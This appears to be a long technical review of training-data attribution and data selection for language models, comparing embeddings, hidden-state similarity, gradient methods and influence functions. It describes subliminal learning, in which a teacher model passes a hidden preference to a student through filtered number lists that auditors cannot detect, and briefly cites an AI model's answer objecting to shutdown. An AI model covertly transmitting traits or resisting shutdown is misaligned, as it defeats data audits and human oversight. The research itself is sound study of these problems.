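| BGE, question and answer | 39 | 10 | 34 | 19 | 8 |
| Contriever, question and answer | 18 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Trained ranker | 77 | 44 | 63 | 59 | 18 |

Even the best of these embedding models found none of the correct sources for almost half of the plain questions. Swapping in unrelated words hurts embeddings of the question and answer together because the vector then represents those words. Embedding only the answer helps in that case but gives much worse results for plain questions, where the answer is often just a name or a short phrase. A user who doesn't know how someone disguised a prompt can't tell whether to include the question.

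The results also depended heavily on the model under study, although the embedding models never used its parameters or hidden states. With plain questions, Sentence-BERT found a source for 77% of the answers from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) but only 29% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The questions and documents were the same, so the difference presumably comes from how the models phrased their answers.

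These figures don't separate failures caused by anti-documents from those caused by unrelated articles. The trained ranker provides indirect evidence that anti-documents matter. This small network maps answers and documents into a shared space, and its training data included anti-documents as examples of wrong matches. It was trained on plain questions covering 80% of the articles and tested on the rest. However, it also learned from many correct matches and other wrong ones, which could account for much of its advantage.

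The ranker could use text embeddings, mean-pooled hidden states of the model under study, or both. Text embeddings worked best for plain and indirect questions. When the questions had swapped words, the ranker found a correct source more than three times as often with hidden states as with text embeddings. A trained ranker can therefore get information about a fact's source from averaged hidden states even when the wording of the query hides it.

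Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier treat this as a search for supporting documents and say that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer. They did not delete any documents or test gradient methods. They count the article that the question was based on as the correct source, even if the model learned the answer from one of its paraphrases.

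## Is similarity a good way to choose training data for a task?

Hidden-state similarity is often a good way to choose fine-tuning data. In several large comparisons, it has matched or beaten gradient methods with less computation. However, its lead over random selection is sometimes within the noise, and the ranking of the methods changes with the data pool, the task and the model.

### How selection differs from attribution

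Someone who wants a model to do well on a task may have a few examples of that task and a large pool of mixed training data. Targeted selection scores everything in the pool against those examples, trains a model on the top-ranked part, and measures how well it does on new questions from the task. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, write the goal as finding the best subset S of a fixed size B:

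Ŝ = the S with |S| = B that minimises (1/M) Σⱼ L(qⱼ, θ trained on S)

Here q₁ to q_M are the example queries. Nobody can train on every possible subset, so selection methods rank the pool by a score, usually cosine similarity.

Unlike attribution, which is about a training run that has already happened, selection is done for a model that doesn't exist yet. The candidate examples may never have been in any model's training set, and the queries come with correct answers instead of the model's own outputs.

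Data selection also has to account for how examples combine. Suppose training on A alone lowers the query loss by 0.3, as does training on its near copy A′, but training on both lowers it by only 0.35. Training on B alone lowers the loss by 0.2, and training on A and B together lowers it by 0.5. Even a perfect ranking of individual examples would put A and A′ at the top, although A and B are the better pair.

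### RDS+ and larger pools

Ivison and colleagues call their version of representation similarity RDS+. It represents each example by the position-weighted average of final hidden states described earlier, compares examples by cosine similarity, and selects them by round-robin. They used it to choose 10,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from the full 5.8 million, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection. The table shows average benchmark scores.

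| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2 embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Most of RDS+'s lead over LESS on the smaller pool comes from one programming benchmark, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6. That benchmark has only 148 problems, so the gap is about 18 problems. On the other six benchmarks, RDS+ led by about half a point on average, though LESS led by 5.2 points on TyDiQA, which tests question answering in several languages. Every score except those for random selection comes from a single run. The results are therefore good evidence that RDS+ can compete with LESS, but weaker evidence that it is better.

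The benefit of a larger pool is clearer. RDS+ gained about four points, and 85% of the gain came from grade-school maths (GSM8K) and open-ended chat. A larger pool probably helps because it contains more examples of each rare kind. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, supplies about 100,000 of the 5.8 million examples, so a random 200,000 would include only about 3,400. But a larger pool does not help every similarity method: the selections made by NV-Embed-v2, which led a standard ranking of embedding models at the time, got worse.

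Scoring such a pool takes far more computation than training on a small selection. By the usual estimate, a forward pass over 5.8 million examples takes roughly 100 times as much computation as two rounds of training on the chosen 10,000. Someone with a fixed amount of computation could skip the scoring and train for two rounds on about 970,000 more random examples instead. Ivison and colleagues found that, with scoring included, RDS+ became worthwhile only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. At that size, a model trained on a single selection for all seven benchmarks scored 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random choice, 49.5 for a mixture assembled by hand, and 50.8 for the whole pool.

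With a newer model and pool, RDS+'s lead over balanced random choice shrank, but its lead over the developers' mixture grew. When Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ scored 76.1, balanced random choice 74.7 and the developers' mixture 73.3. RDS+ can still score lower than training on the full pool. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) tested selections of 70,000 and 100,000 examples from two million, and RDS+ scored 0.7 and 0.9 points lower. Reducing the dimensions of the representations before selecting raised the scores above the full pool's.

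### Selection in *DATE-LM*

Jiao and colleagues included data selection in their *DATE-LM* benchmark. For fine-tuning, they used each method to choose 10,000 of 200,000 examples for a target task, with 8 or 100 examples of the task as queries. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each selection with LoRA. The last column gives the total computation for selection and training, relative to random choice.

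| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, three runs | 60.9, 59.4, 60.2 | 59.1, 60.1, 59.6 | 65.3, 66.3, 65.3 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| RepSim (last token) | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

RDS+ had the best score on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its MMLU score is 2.2 points above the random average, about three times the standard deviation of the random runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that spread, so a fourth random selection would land at least as far from the average about one time in eight. On GSM8K, RDS+ matched the random average, and on BBH it beat the best random run by 0.6. The gradient methods did no better than random choice on average, although they took nearly twice the computation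 of RDS+. To save computation, Jiao and colleagues ran LESS with one checkpoint instead of several, which may have weakened it.

The pre-training experiment started from a one-billion-parameter model that had trained on web text for 10,000 or 30,000 steps. Each method chose 100,000 of a million documents by scoring them against LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The model then trained on the chosen documents for 200 more steps. The table gives average accuracy on seven other benchmarks.

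| Method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| RepSim | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13× |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

MATES trains a small model to predict how much each document would help. The classifier rates how educational a text is, without using LAMBADA or the model being trained. Changing the random seed changes the average by at most 0.1 points, so all the methods probably beat random choice. But they differ from one another by at most half a point, and BM25, RepSim and gradient cosine are practically tied. The choice among these three therefore depends on computation, and BM25 needs the least.

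### Comparing representations under one selection rule

Published methods often differ in how they select examples as well as in how they score them. LESS originally took the examples with the highest score for any one query. Nayak and colleagues found that this rule usually did worse than round-robin selection with the same gradients, perhaps because the examples it selects are useful for only some of the queries. They therefore used round-robin selection for all three methods when they compared RDS+, GTR embeddings and LESS on a pool of about 198,000 examples.

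One experiment sorted the pool by distance from the queries under each representation, divided it into ten parts, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each part. With LESS, the loss on the queries rose steadily with distance. With RDS+ and GTR, distance had little relation to the loss, and for RDS+ on BBH the farthest part gave the lowest loss.

The 500 examples nearest by GTR gave better benchmark scores than the 500 nearest by LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher query loss. One likely reason is that the loss depends on the exact wording of a reference answer, while most of these benchmarks check only whether the final answer is right.

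When Nayak and colleagues varied the selection from 500 to 10,000 examples, LESS scored best on three of five tasks and RDS+ scored best on GSM8K. On a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and GTR matched or beat LESS on BBH, programming and GSM8K, while LESS stayed ahead on TyDiQA. Random selection became more competitive as the number of selected examples grew. In some cases no selection helped. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B did better without fine-tuning than with it, so the methods differed only in how much the training lowered its score.

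Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, tested what happens when the score includes the model's errors. Their method uses the gradient of the output layer alone, which combines hidden states with prediction errors and takes only a forward pass to compute. They repeated the ten-part experiment with Llama 2 7B and found an average rank correlation of 0.86 between distance and query loss, close to LESS and far above RDS+. Extracting the vectors took about a tenth of the computation LESS needed. (Another way to avoid gradients is to train an embedding model to imitate their scores.)

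The improvement in benchmark scores is harder to establish. Across 60 combinations of model, task and selection size, LESSER's scores differed by an average of 1.3 points from LESS, 2.2 from RDS+ and 2.6 from random selection. These are averages of absolute differences, so they show that LESSER scored closest to LESS, but not which method scored best.

### Length, diversity and the choice of queries

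A representation can do well because of the kind of example it favours. Nayak and colleagues found that RDS+ and GTR chose longer examples than LESS, and suspect that the extra length helped RDS+ and GTR at larger selection sizes. The effect of length is easier to see in *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), which selected 10,000 of 93,000 long solutions to maths problems. The table shows the amount of text in each selection and the trained model's average score on eight maths tests.

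| Method | Tokens (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| LESS | 70.6 | 57.0 |
| RDS+ | 85.2 | 58.2 |
| Longest solutions | 142.3 | 58.7 |
| DeGMatch | 86.9 | 60.7 |

RDS+ beat LESS, but its selection contained 21% more text, and taking the longest solutions did slightly better than either. DeGMatch beat RDS+ by 2.5 points with almost the same amount of text, so length can't explain everything. DeGMatch first uses a separate embedding model to shortlist problems similar to the target, then ranks their solutions by gradients. Before ranking, it subtracts the average gradient and removes the directions in which the gradients vary most. Lee and colleagues found that these shared directions hid the differences between maths tests. Format is also a confound, since LESS favours examples whose answers have the same form as the target's.

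Jiao and colleagues controlled diversity in the pre-training test by adding random noise to every method's scores before taking the top documents. A higher temperature adds more noise, which makes the selection more varied and less faithful to the original ranking. If two documents have scores of 2 and 1, the first is about 22,000 times as likely as the second to rank higher at a temperature of 0.1, but only 1.6 times as likely at a temperature of 2. They tried four temperatures for each method and reported the best result. Some attribution methods did worse than random choice when the temperature was badly chosen, so tuning it for only one method could easily make the wrong method look best.

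Variety matters most when the selection is small, because each near copy then takes up a larger share of it. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, reward examples for relevance to the target and penalise them for similarity to others in the selection. The advantage of this method grew as they selected less data.

The results can depend heavily on the choice of queries. In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, GSM8K had only eight queries, so each determined 1,250 of the 10,000 selected examples. They also tried selecting data for all seven benchmarks with queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. With Llama 2 7B, the average score barely changed, from 50.9 to 50.4. With Llama 3.1 8B and the newer pool, it fell from 76.1 to 67.3, well below the score for randomly chosen data. The chat score rose,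 but the TyDiQA score dropped from 72.1 to 49.4. RDS+ computed similarity the same way both times, so the change in queries caused the drop.

### Useful data and influential data

In the pre-training test, measuring influence accurately did little to improve data selection. Jiao and colleagues included a version of MATES that trains the model for one step on a single document and records how the model's performance on LAMBADA changes. This measures the document's immediate effect directly, but it takes a lot of computation. After 30,000 steps, selecting by these measurements gave an average of 50.36, only 0.13 above RepSim and 0.27 below the classifier, which uses no information about the model. Accurate scores for single documents may help so little because the chosen documents overlap, or because the documents that help with LAMBADA are not the best ones for the other benchmarks.

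Very different selections can also have similar effects. Zhang and colleagues found that LESSER and LESS ranked single examples differently but chose sets with partly aligned gradients. Averaging can explain this. Suppose that every gradient has length 1 and consists of a small component common to all relevant examples plus unrelated noise, so that any two have a cosine similarity of only 0.05. Averaging 1,000 such gradients cancels most of the noise, so two sets of that size with no examples in common have average gradients with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Training on either set would push the model in nearly the same direction, at least at first. Either set is therefore equally good for selection, but an attribution method has to distinguish them because the model may have trained on only one.

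A good selection result is therefore evidence that the top-ranked examples, as a group, include useful training data. It does not show that the score can identify harmful examples, predict the effect of removing one, or find what caused a particular answer. In *DATE-LM*, RepSim chose slightly better fine-tuning data than LESS for two of the three tasks. But when Jiao and colleagues removed suspected unsafe examples from a training set, the model's behaviour changed more when LESS had picked the examples than when RepSim had.

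## Where do semantic similarity and counterfactual influence come apart?

Training data can change a model's behaviour without resembling it. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that trained models on different data and compared them. A document can also closely resemble an output it didn't help produce, but the evidence for this consists mostly of influence-function estimates, which retraining doesn't always confirm.

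### A preference learned from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that never mentions it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A second model, the student, started from the same parameters but was not told that it loved owls. After fine-tuning on the teacher's lists, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

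Training on numbers alone does not explain the preference, because lists that the teacher wrote without the instruction did not create it. The effect also generally disappeared when the student had a different base model. This rules out a readable message about owls in the lists, because other models should have been able to learn from it too.

Researchers also filter the data before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a set-up in which a check removes any visible reference to the trait, and the student trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Such checks are necessary because teachers can leave obvious traces. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a lion-loving teacher wrote lists of first names, and Lionel made up 7.9% of them and Leo 6.0% before a language-model judge removed both. An embedding might have linked those names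 to lions.

When the training data is filtered numbers, a text embedding has nothing to match, because the query is a question about animals with the answer "owl" and every training example is a list of numbers. Lists written with and without the instruction look alike, so an embedder should place both about equally far from the query. Even if their digits differed in some regular way, nothing in the embedder's training would link one set to owls. If the training data also included a page about birds of prey, that page would rank first, even if removing it left the preference for owls unchanged.

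These experiments measure the influence of the dataset as a whole. Comparing students trained on the two sets of lists does not show how much any single list contributed.

Ordinary prose can also pass on a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano learned preferences from faithful paraphrases written by a copy of itself that already had them. The effect was strong for two of the five preferences, weak for two and absent for one. The paper also tested text that contradicted the preference, and suggests that contradiction might block the effect only under stronger pressure. Embedding similarity would be misleading for such text in another way, because a passage that disparages dolphins is close to a query about dolphins for reasons unrelated to its wording.

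It isn't clear how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA and notes that OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the models on which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. But the lists seem to contain the trait even when a student fails to learn it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a written prompt that captures a dataset's effect on a model, and could recover the teacher's trait from number lists.

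### Why the starting parameters matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared base model helps. In a simplified version, teacher and student both start at θ₀, and the teacher acquires the trait through one small training step. If g is the gradient of the loss on the trait query, the teacher moves to θ₀ − εg. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs for a list of numbers change with each parameter. The teacher's outputs for that list then differ from the student's by about −εJg. If the student trains to match them under a squared loss, the gradient of its loss is εJᵀJg. The dot product of this gradient with the gradient of the trait query is

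g · (εJᵀJg) = ε‖Jg‖²

This is a squared length times a positive number, so it is never negative. A small step towards the teacher's outputs on any input therefore lowers the student's loss on the trait query or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. The numbers only need to depend on some of the parameters that the teacher changed, and don't have to be about the trait.

Each example may have a tiny effect. If g is (1, 0) and the only output has rates (0.1, 2), then ‖Jg‖² is 0.01. But the effects of thousands of lists add up because they all push in the same direction, whereas the effects of unrelated examples partly cancel. If the student has a different base model, it has its own J and g, and the dot product can be positive or negative.

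The theorem does not directly cover the main experiments. Language-model students train for many steps on sampled text, and a teacher that only received an instruction has the same parameters as the student. Recent work suggests that the instruction shifts the teacher's hidden states in a consistent direction, and that the student learns the same shift. This creates a problem for RepSim as well as for embeddings, because if training moves nearly all of the student's hidden states in the same direction, the shift is common to every list and does not help rank them.

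### Can attribution methods find the responsible numbers?

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested gradient methods on this problem, but not RepSim or embeddings. They used three open models with one to seven billion parameters and three animals per model. For each method, they ranked the number lists and divided the ranking into ten equal parts. They then measured influence directly by training new students on each part and asking each student for its favourite animal 200 times. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

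EK-FAC worked well for dogs on Qwen2.5-3B. Training on the 30% of lists it ranked highest passed on the preference for dogs as strongly as training on all of them. Students trained only on low-ranked lists named dogs less often than the original model. EK-FAC was much less successful for elephants on the same model. On OLMo-3-7B, the preference for dogs was the only one for which any method could reliably rank whole lists. Gradient cosine and a variant of it had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

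Ranking individual tokens worked better. Previous work found that teachers with different favourite animals write nearly identical lists when they always choose the most likely next token. The few tokens where the lists differ, called divergence tokens, make up about 10% of the data here, and excluding them from the loss largely prevents the preference from spreading. A score for a whole list averages these tokens with many irrelevant ones, as a score for a whole document did in the invented-function experiments. Divergence tokens were usually a better guide than EK-FAC, but finding them requires several alternative teachers, which someone auditing an unknown dataset is unlikely to have.

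Weckbecker and colleagues mention, but did not test, a less demanding alternative that projects each training example onto the direction the student has learned. Like Vector Filter, it would use the model's hidden states but replace the query with a direction.

### Procedures instead of answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked which pre-training documents help a model to answer simple maths questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to estimate the influence of five million documents on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions, such as finding the slope of the line between two points. They did not check these estimates by repeating the pre-training.

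They then checked whether the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, the top 0.01%, contained the answer.

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The data did contain intermediate steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. The researchers found these in a random subset of the documents, all ranked below the top 500. The highest-ranked documents for the reasoning questions often showed how to solve that type of problem instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics that explained how to compute a slope, such as a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line through two points.

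A document with high influence on one slope question also tended to have high influence on the others, even though the questions used different numbers. To check whether similar wording explained this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The influence scores for these were mostly uncorrelated. Some of the original correlation did seem to come from the way the models set out their steps.

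These results are stronger evidence against searching for the answer's words than against similarity in general. Ruis and colleagues did not test embeddings, and the embedding of a slope question might well be close to that of a tutorial on slopes. The JavaScript function would be harder to match because it shares little wording with the question. A similarity ranking might also put worked examples with the same numbers first, although their estimated influence was low.

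Ruis and colleagues' main alternative explanation is that the sample was too small. Five million documents are a small part of the pre-training data, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning may have been rare and absent from the sample. They consider this unlikely because the top documents were relevant and the scores were consistent across questions. In a retraining test they ran on fine-tuning data, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered a model's accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random or by gradient similarity.

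Experiments on grammar provide evidence that models can learn a form from data that lacks it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study in which Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training set. Models trained on the rest still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. A similarity search for such a phrase would find the sentences whose removal made little difference. However, in a study with invented words, models learned from direct examples but not from indirect evidence, so the result may not apply to all grammatical forms.

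### The same words in another order

The clearest evidence for resemblance without influence comes from changing word order. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that influential passages about the first US president nearly always mentioned the office before the name George Washington. To test whether the order mattered, the paper used an invented president and estimated how much various artificial training sentences would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff".

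Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded. Influence fell sharply when the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia". Deleting the part about the presidency from this reversed sentence made essentially no difference, so its remaining influence came from the name alone.

BM25 ignores word order, so it gives the original and reversed sentences the same score. An embedding would probably give them similar scores too, since they state the same fact in the same words.

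The same thing happened with translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, one training passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an estimated influence of 0.116, meaning that adding one copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the query's answer by about that much. When the researchers put the Mandarin first, the estimate fell to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

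They suggest this happens because a model processes the text it has already read from its lower layers upwards, but forms its detailed predictions in the upper layers. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" therefore changes how the lower layers process the name as input, while the query requires the upper layers to predict it. Because the layers have separate parameters, changing the lower layers does not directly change the upper ones.

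These influence scores are estimates, and the researchers warn that a model might generalise across word orders during actual training in ways their method cannot detect. But training experiments support the main result. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on statements about invented people and found that the models could not answer when a question reversed the order of the statement. Madsen and colleagues list this "reversal curse" among the documented failures of models that predict text from left to right. A model can therefore train on a sentence that states the fact a query asks for and still be unable to answer the query.

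### From shared words to shared themes

How much influence differs from semantic similarity also depends on the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compares models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One query was an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with this answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject; one was about Anglican churches in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert.

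The researchers then translated this query and another into Korean and Turkish. They took the ten English passages with the most influence on the original queries and estimated their influence on the translations. The estimated influence was close to zero for the smallest model and rose steadily with model size.

An external embedding cannot reflect this change because it doesn't depend on the model under study. A multilingual embedder that matched the Korean query to English passages would be misleading for the smallest model and more accurate for the largest. Word matching would have the opposite problem. RepSim, which the study did not test, could in principle reflect the change, since a larger model may represent a text and its translation more similarly.

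Calculating influence over only the middle third of the layers favoured passages that shared a theme with the query, while the lower and upper thirds favoured passages that shared phrases with it. For a query about measuring inflation, the top passage for the upper layers named the Consumer Price Index, the answer, while the top passage for the middle layers discussed several other economic indicators. RepSim usually uses last-layer vectors, so it may miss some of the more abstract connections.

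The examples may make influence look more thematic than it is. The researchers usually left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these passages often seemed irrelevant. They say they do not know whether such scores were errors or real effects. They also searched only part of the pre-training data.

### How reliable is estimated influence as a yardstick?

When similarity and estimated influence disagree, the influence estimate may be wrong. For large networks, influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one example gained a little weight while the model's parameters and its outputs on the other data stayed close to their current values. This is narrower than the result of retraining because it leaves out anything that would have gone differently earlier in training.

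In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates predict the effect of changing the data. They fine-tuned four open models with one to seven billion parameters and studied whether they declined to answer questions with no known answer. Using EK-FAC, they selected the 2.5% of training examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most ("helpful") and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most ("harmful"). They then deleted each group or doubled its weight, and retrained the models with the data in the same order.

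The effects were unstable, often no better than those of changing random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. The researchers then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers to either decline or give a definite reply. This changed the models' behaviour much more than the earlier changes had, and more than rewriting random examples did.

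They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are safer. The model scored 0.841 without any changes to the data.

| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
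| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

If the estimates were right, deleting the "helpful" examples should have made the model less safe and deleting the "harmful" ones safer, but the scores were identical. Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples lowered the safety score and doubling the weight of the "harmful" ones raised it, the reverse of the prediction. Both differences were small, and deleting random examples changed the score more. Only rewriting answers to discourage refusal had a large effect, which was greatest for the "helpful" examples. On another safety test, rewriting random examples the same way reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the "helpful" ones.

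Luo and colleagues also compared influence functions with a method based on hidden states. They found a direction in the model's hidden states that represents unanswerable questions and chose the training examples furthest along it. Rewriting these examples to give definite answers worked about as well as rewriting those chosen with influence functions. Rewriting the hidden-state examples to decline had little effect, probably because many already declined. The hidden-state method therefore found examples of the behaviour, whereas influence functions found examples where a different answer would change the model more.

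This result weakens the case against similarity wherever the comparison relies on estimated influence. If two rankings disagree and neither predicts what deletion does, we can't tell from the disagreement which is wrong. This problem affects the findings of Ruis and colleagues and the word-order scores, but not the subliminal learning results, which come from comparing trained models.

But estimated influence did better in the experiment on Wikipedia facts, where deleting the examples that EK-FAC chose lowered accuracy far more than deleting the sentences that stated the facts. The results in Luo and colleagues' experiment may be weaker because other examples teach the same behaviour as the deleted ones, so removing 2.5% of the data changes little. Another possible reason is that the estimates predict changes in the probability of particular answers, while Luo and colleagues measured how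 often the models declined. Li and colleagues' explanations for poor influence estimates may also apply.

Better measures of counterfactual influence exist for small datasets. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how removing each document would change the query's loss. It applied MAGIC to 72 documents and checked the predictions by leaving out groups of documents. In each of ten runs, MAGIC ranked five such groups in the correct order. A random ranking would be correct once in 120 tries, and practically never in all ten runs. The scores still depended on the order of the documents in training.

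Checking influence directly by retraining models also takes a lot of compute. The tests in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU hours.

### Similarity without a causal claim

One reply to these problems is that similarity doesn't have to measure influence. Madsen and colleagues take this position for Steerling-8B's retrieval of training data. They only identify which training examples the model represents as similar to its output, and say that they "do not claim training influence". Subliminal learning isn't a counterexample to this use of similarity, because a method that measures only resemblance should find none between owls and lists of numbers.

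Their narrower claim requires the similarity scores to reflect the model's own representations, not an outside measure. They say this condition holds when the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the model's predictions.

Steerling-8B's index does not meet this condition. It stores vectors for about 11 billion passages, all produced by a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. To search it, the system averages Steerling's hidden states over a passage of output and uses a small network to convert the result into the embedding model's space. The search therefore returns passages that the embedding model places near the converted query, which may not be the ones that Steerling itself represents as similar.

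In the published accuracy test, Madsen and colleagues used the stored vectors of 1,000 passages from the index as queries and found the original passage among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the index loses little. But the queries never passed through Steerling or the conversion network, so the test does not measure how well that step works or resolve the objection above.

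A text's hidden states can be close to those of a model's output even if the text had no influence on the model, because hidden states can be computed for any text, including text the model never trained on. For example, a newspaper article published after training ended could be closer to an output than anything in the training set. Closeness therefore describes how the finished model processes two texts, and being in the training data adds only that a text could have had an effect.

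Semantic similarity is enough to answer some of an auditor's questions. If an output repeats a private letter or a licensed article almost word for word, a close match in the training data shows that the data contained it. A company may have to act on that whether or not the document caused the output. An auditor can also use matches to find test questions that leaked into the training data, or to help choose which documents to remove in a retraining experiment. An external embedding is good enough for these purposes because the auditor can check the retrieved text by reading it.

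Other questions need a causal answer. Madsen and colleagues suggest using retrieval to audit whether a model generalises from proprietary fine-tuning data or relies on its pre-training. Suppose a company's manual and a public web page describe the same repair. Both will be similar to the model's answer, whichever one it learned the repair from. Determining whether it learned from the manual would require comparing the model with one trained without it.

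A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. If the index is complete and the search accurate, the result may support the claim that the data contain no near copy of an output, but it cannot show that the data are safe. An auditor who searched the filtered number lists for anything about owls would find no match, yet a model trained on them could still come to prefer owls.

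## Can an embedding be trained to predict influence?

An embedding model can learn to predict influence, at least for fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues found that GTE-Small, a small embedder, had an average LDS of 0.08 on instruction-tuned language models. They then trained it on the results of thousands of small fine-tuning runs, and its LDS rose to 0.26, higher than that of any gradient method they tested. The trained version, AirRep, still represents a text as 384 numbers and scores a training example with a dot product.

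### Labels from 10,000 fine-tuning runs

To make the labels, Sun and colleagues draw 10,000 examples as queries and 100,000 as training data. They draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples each from the training data, fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B on each subset, and record its loss on every query. They repeat the procedure 100 times, for a total of 10,000 fine-tuning runs and 100 million losses. They train one version of AirRep on data from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, and another on data from UltraChat, a large set of chatbot conversations.

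Some queries are harder than others, so the label for a query x and a subset Sᵢ compares the loss with the average over all 100 subsets:

rᵢ = −(loss on x after training on Sᵢ − mean loss on x) / (variance of the loss on x)

A positive rᵢ means that Sᵢ helped more than the average subset. (The aim is to put all queries on a similar scale, which would require the standard deviation, but the published formula has the variance.)

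AirRep gives each subset a score fᵢ, and training adjusts the embedder until the scores put the subsets in the right order. The loss is a sum over all pairs in which rᵢ is greater than rⱼ:

−Σ wᵢⱼ log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The weight wᵢⱼ is rᵢ − rⱼ, capped at 5. It is 0 if the difference is below 0.1, because chance variation between training runs could easily reverse so small a gap. Suppose three subsets have labels of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.35. The second and third differ by only 0.05, so that pair has a weight of 0. The first should rank above the second, and that pair has a weight of 0.8. If AirRep scores the first and second equally, the pair adds 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55 to the loss. If it scores the first higher by 2, the pair adds 0.10.

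### Scoring a group

Each label describes the joint effect of 1,000 examples, so AirRep needs a score for a whole subset. Most methods add up the individual scores. AirRep takes a weighted average of the examples' vectors instead:

f(x, S) = e(x) · Σᵢ αᵢ e(zᵢ), where αᵢ = exp|e(x) · e(zᵢ)| / Σⱼ exp|e(x) · e(zⱼ)|

Examples with a strongly positive or strongly negative dot product get most of the weight. If three examples have dot products of 3, 0 and −1 with the query, their weights are 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. The group's score is then 2.4, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. The weighting reduces the noise that many distant examples would add. When AirRep ranks single documents, the weight is always 1, so scoring each document still takes only one dot product.

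The weights also produce diminishing returns. If 50 of a group's 1,000 examples have a dot product of 3 with the query and the rest have 0, the group's score is 1.5. With 100 matching examples instead of 50, the score rises only to 2.1, whereas a sum would double. The influence of real training data often has diminishing returns too, because examples repeat one another. Sun and colleagues connect their weights to a theorem about the influence of groups, but the connection is loose. The theorem's weights depend on how well an example matches the rest of the group, while AirRep's depend on how well it matches the query.

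### Results on four datasets

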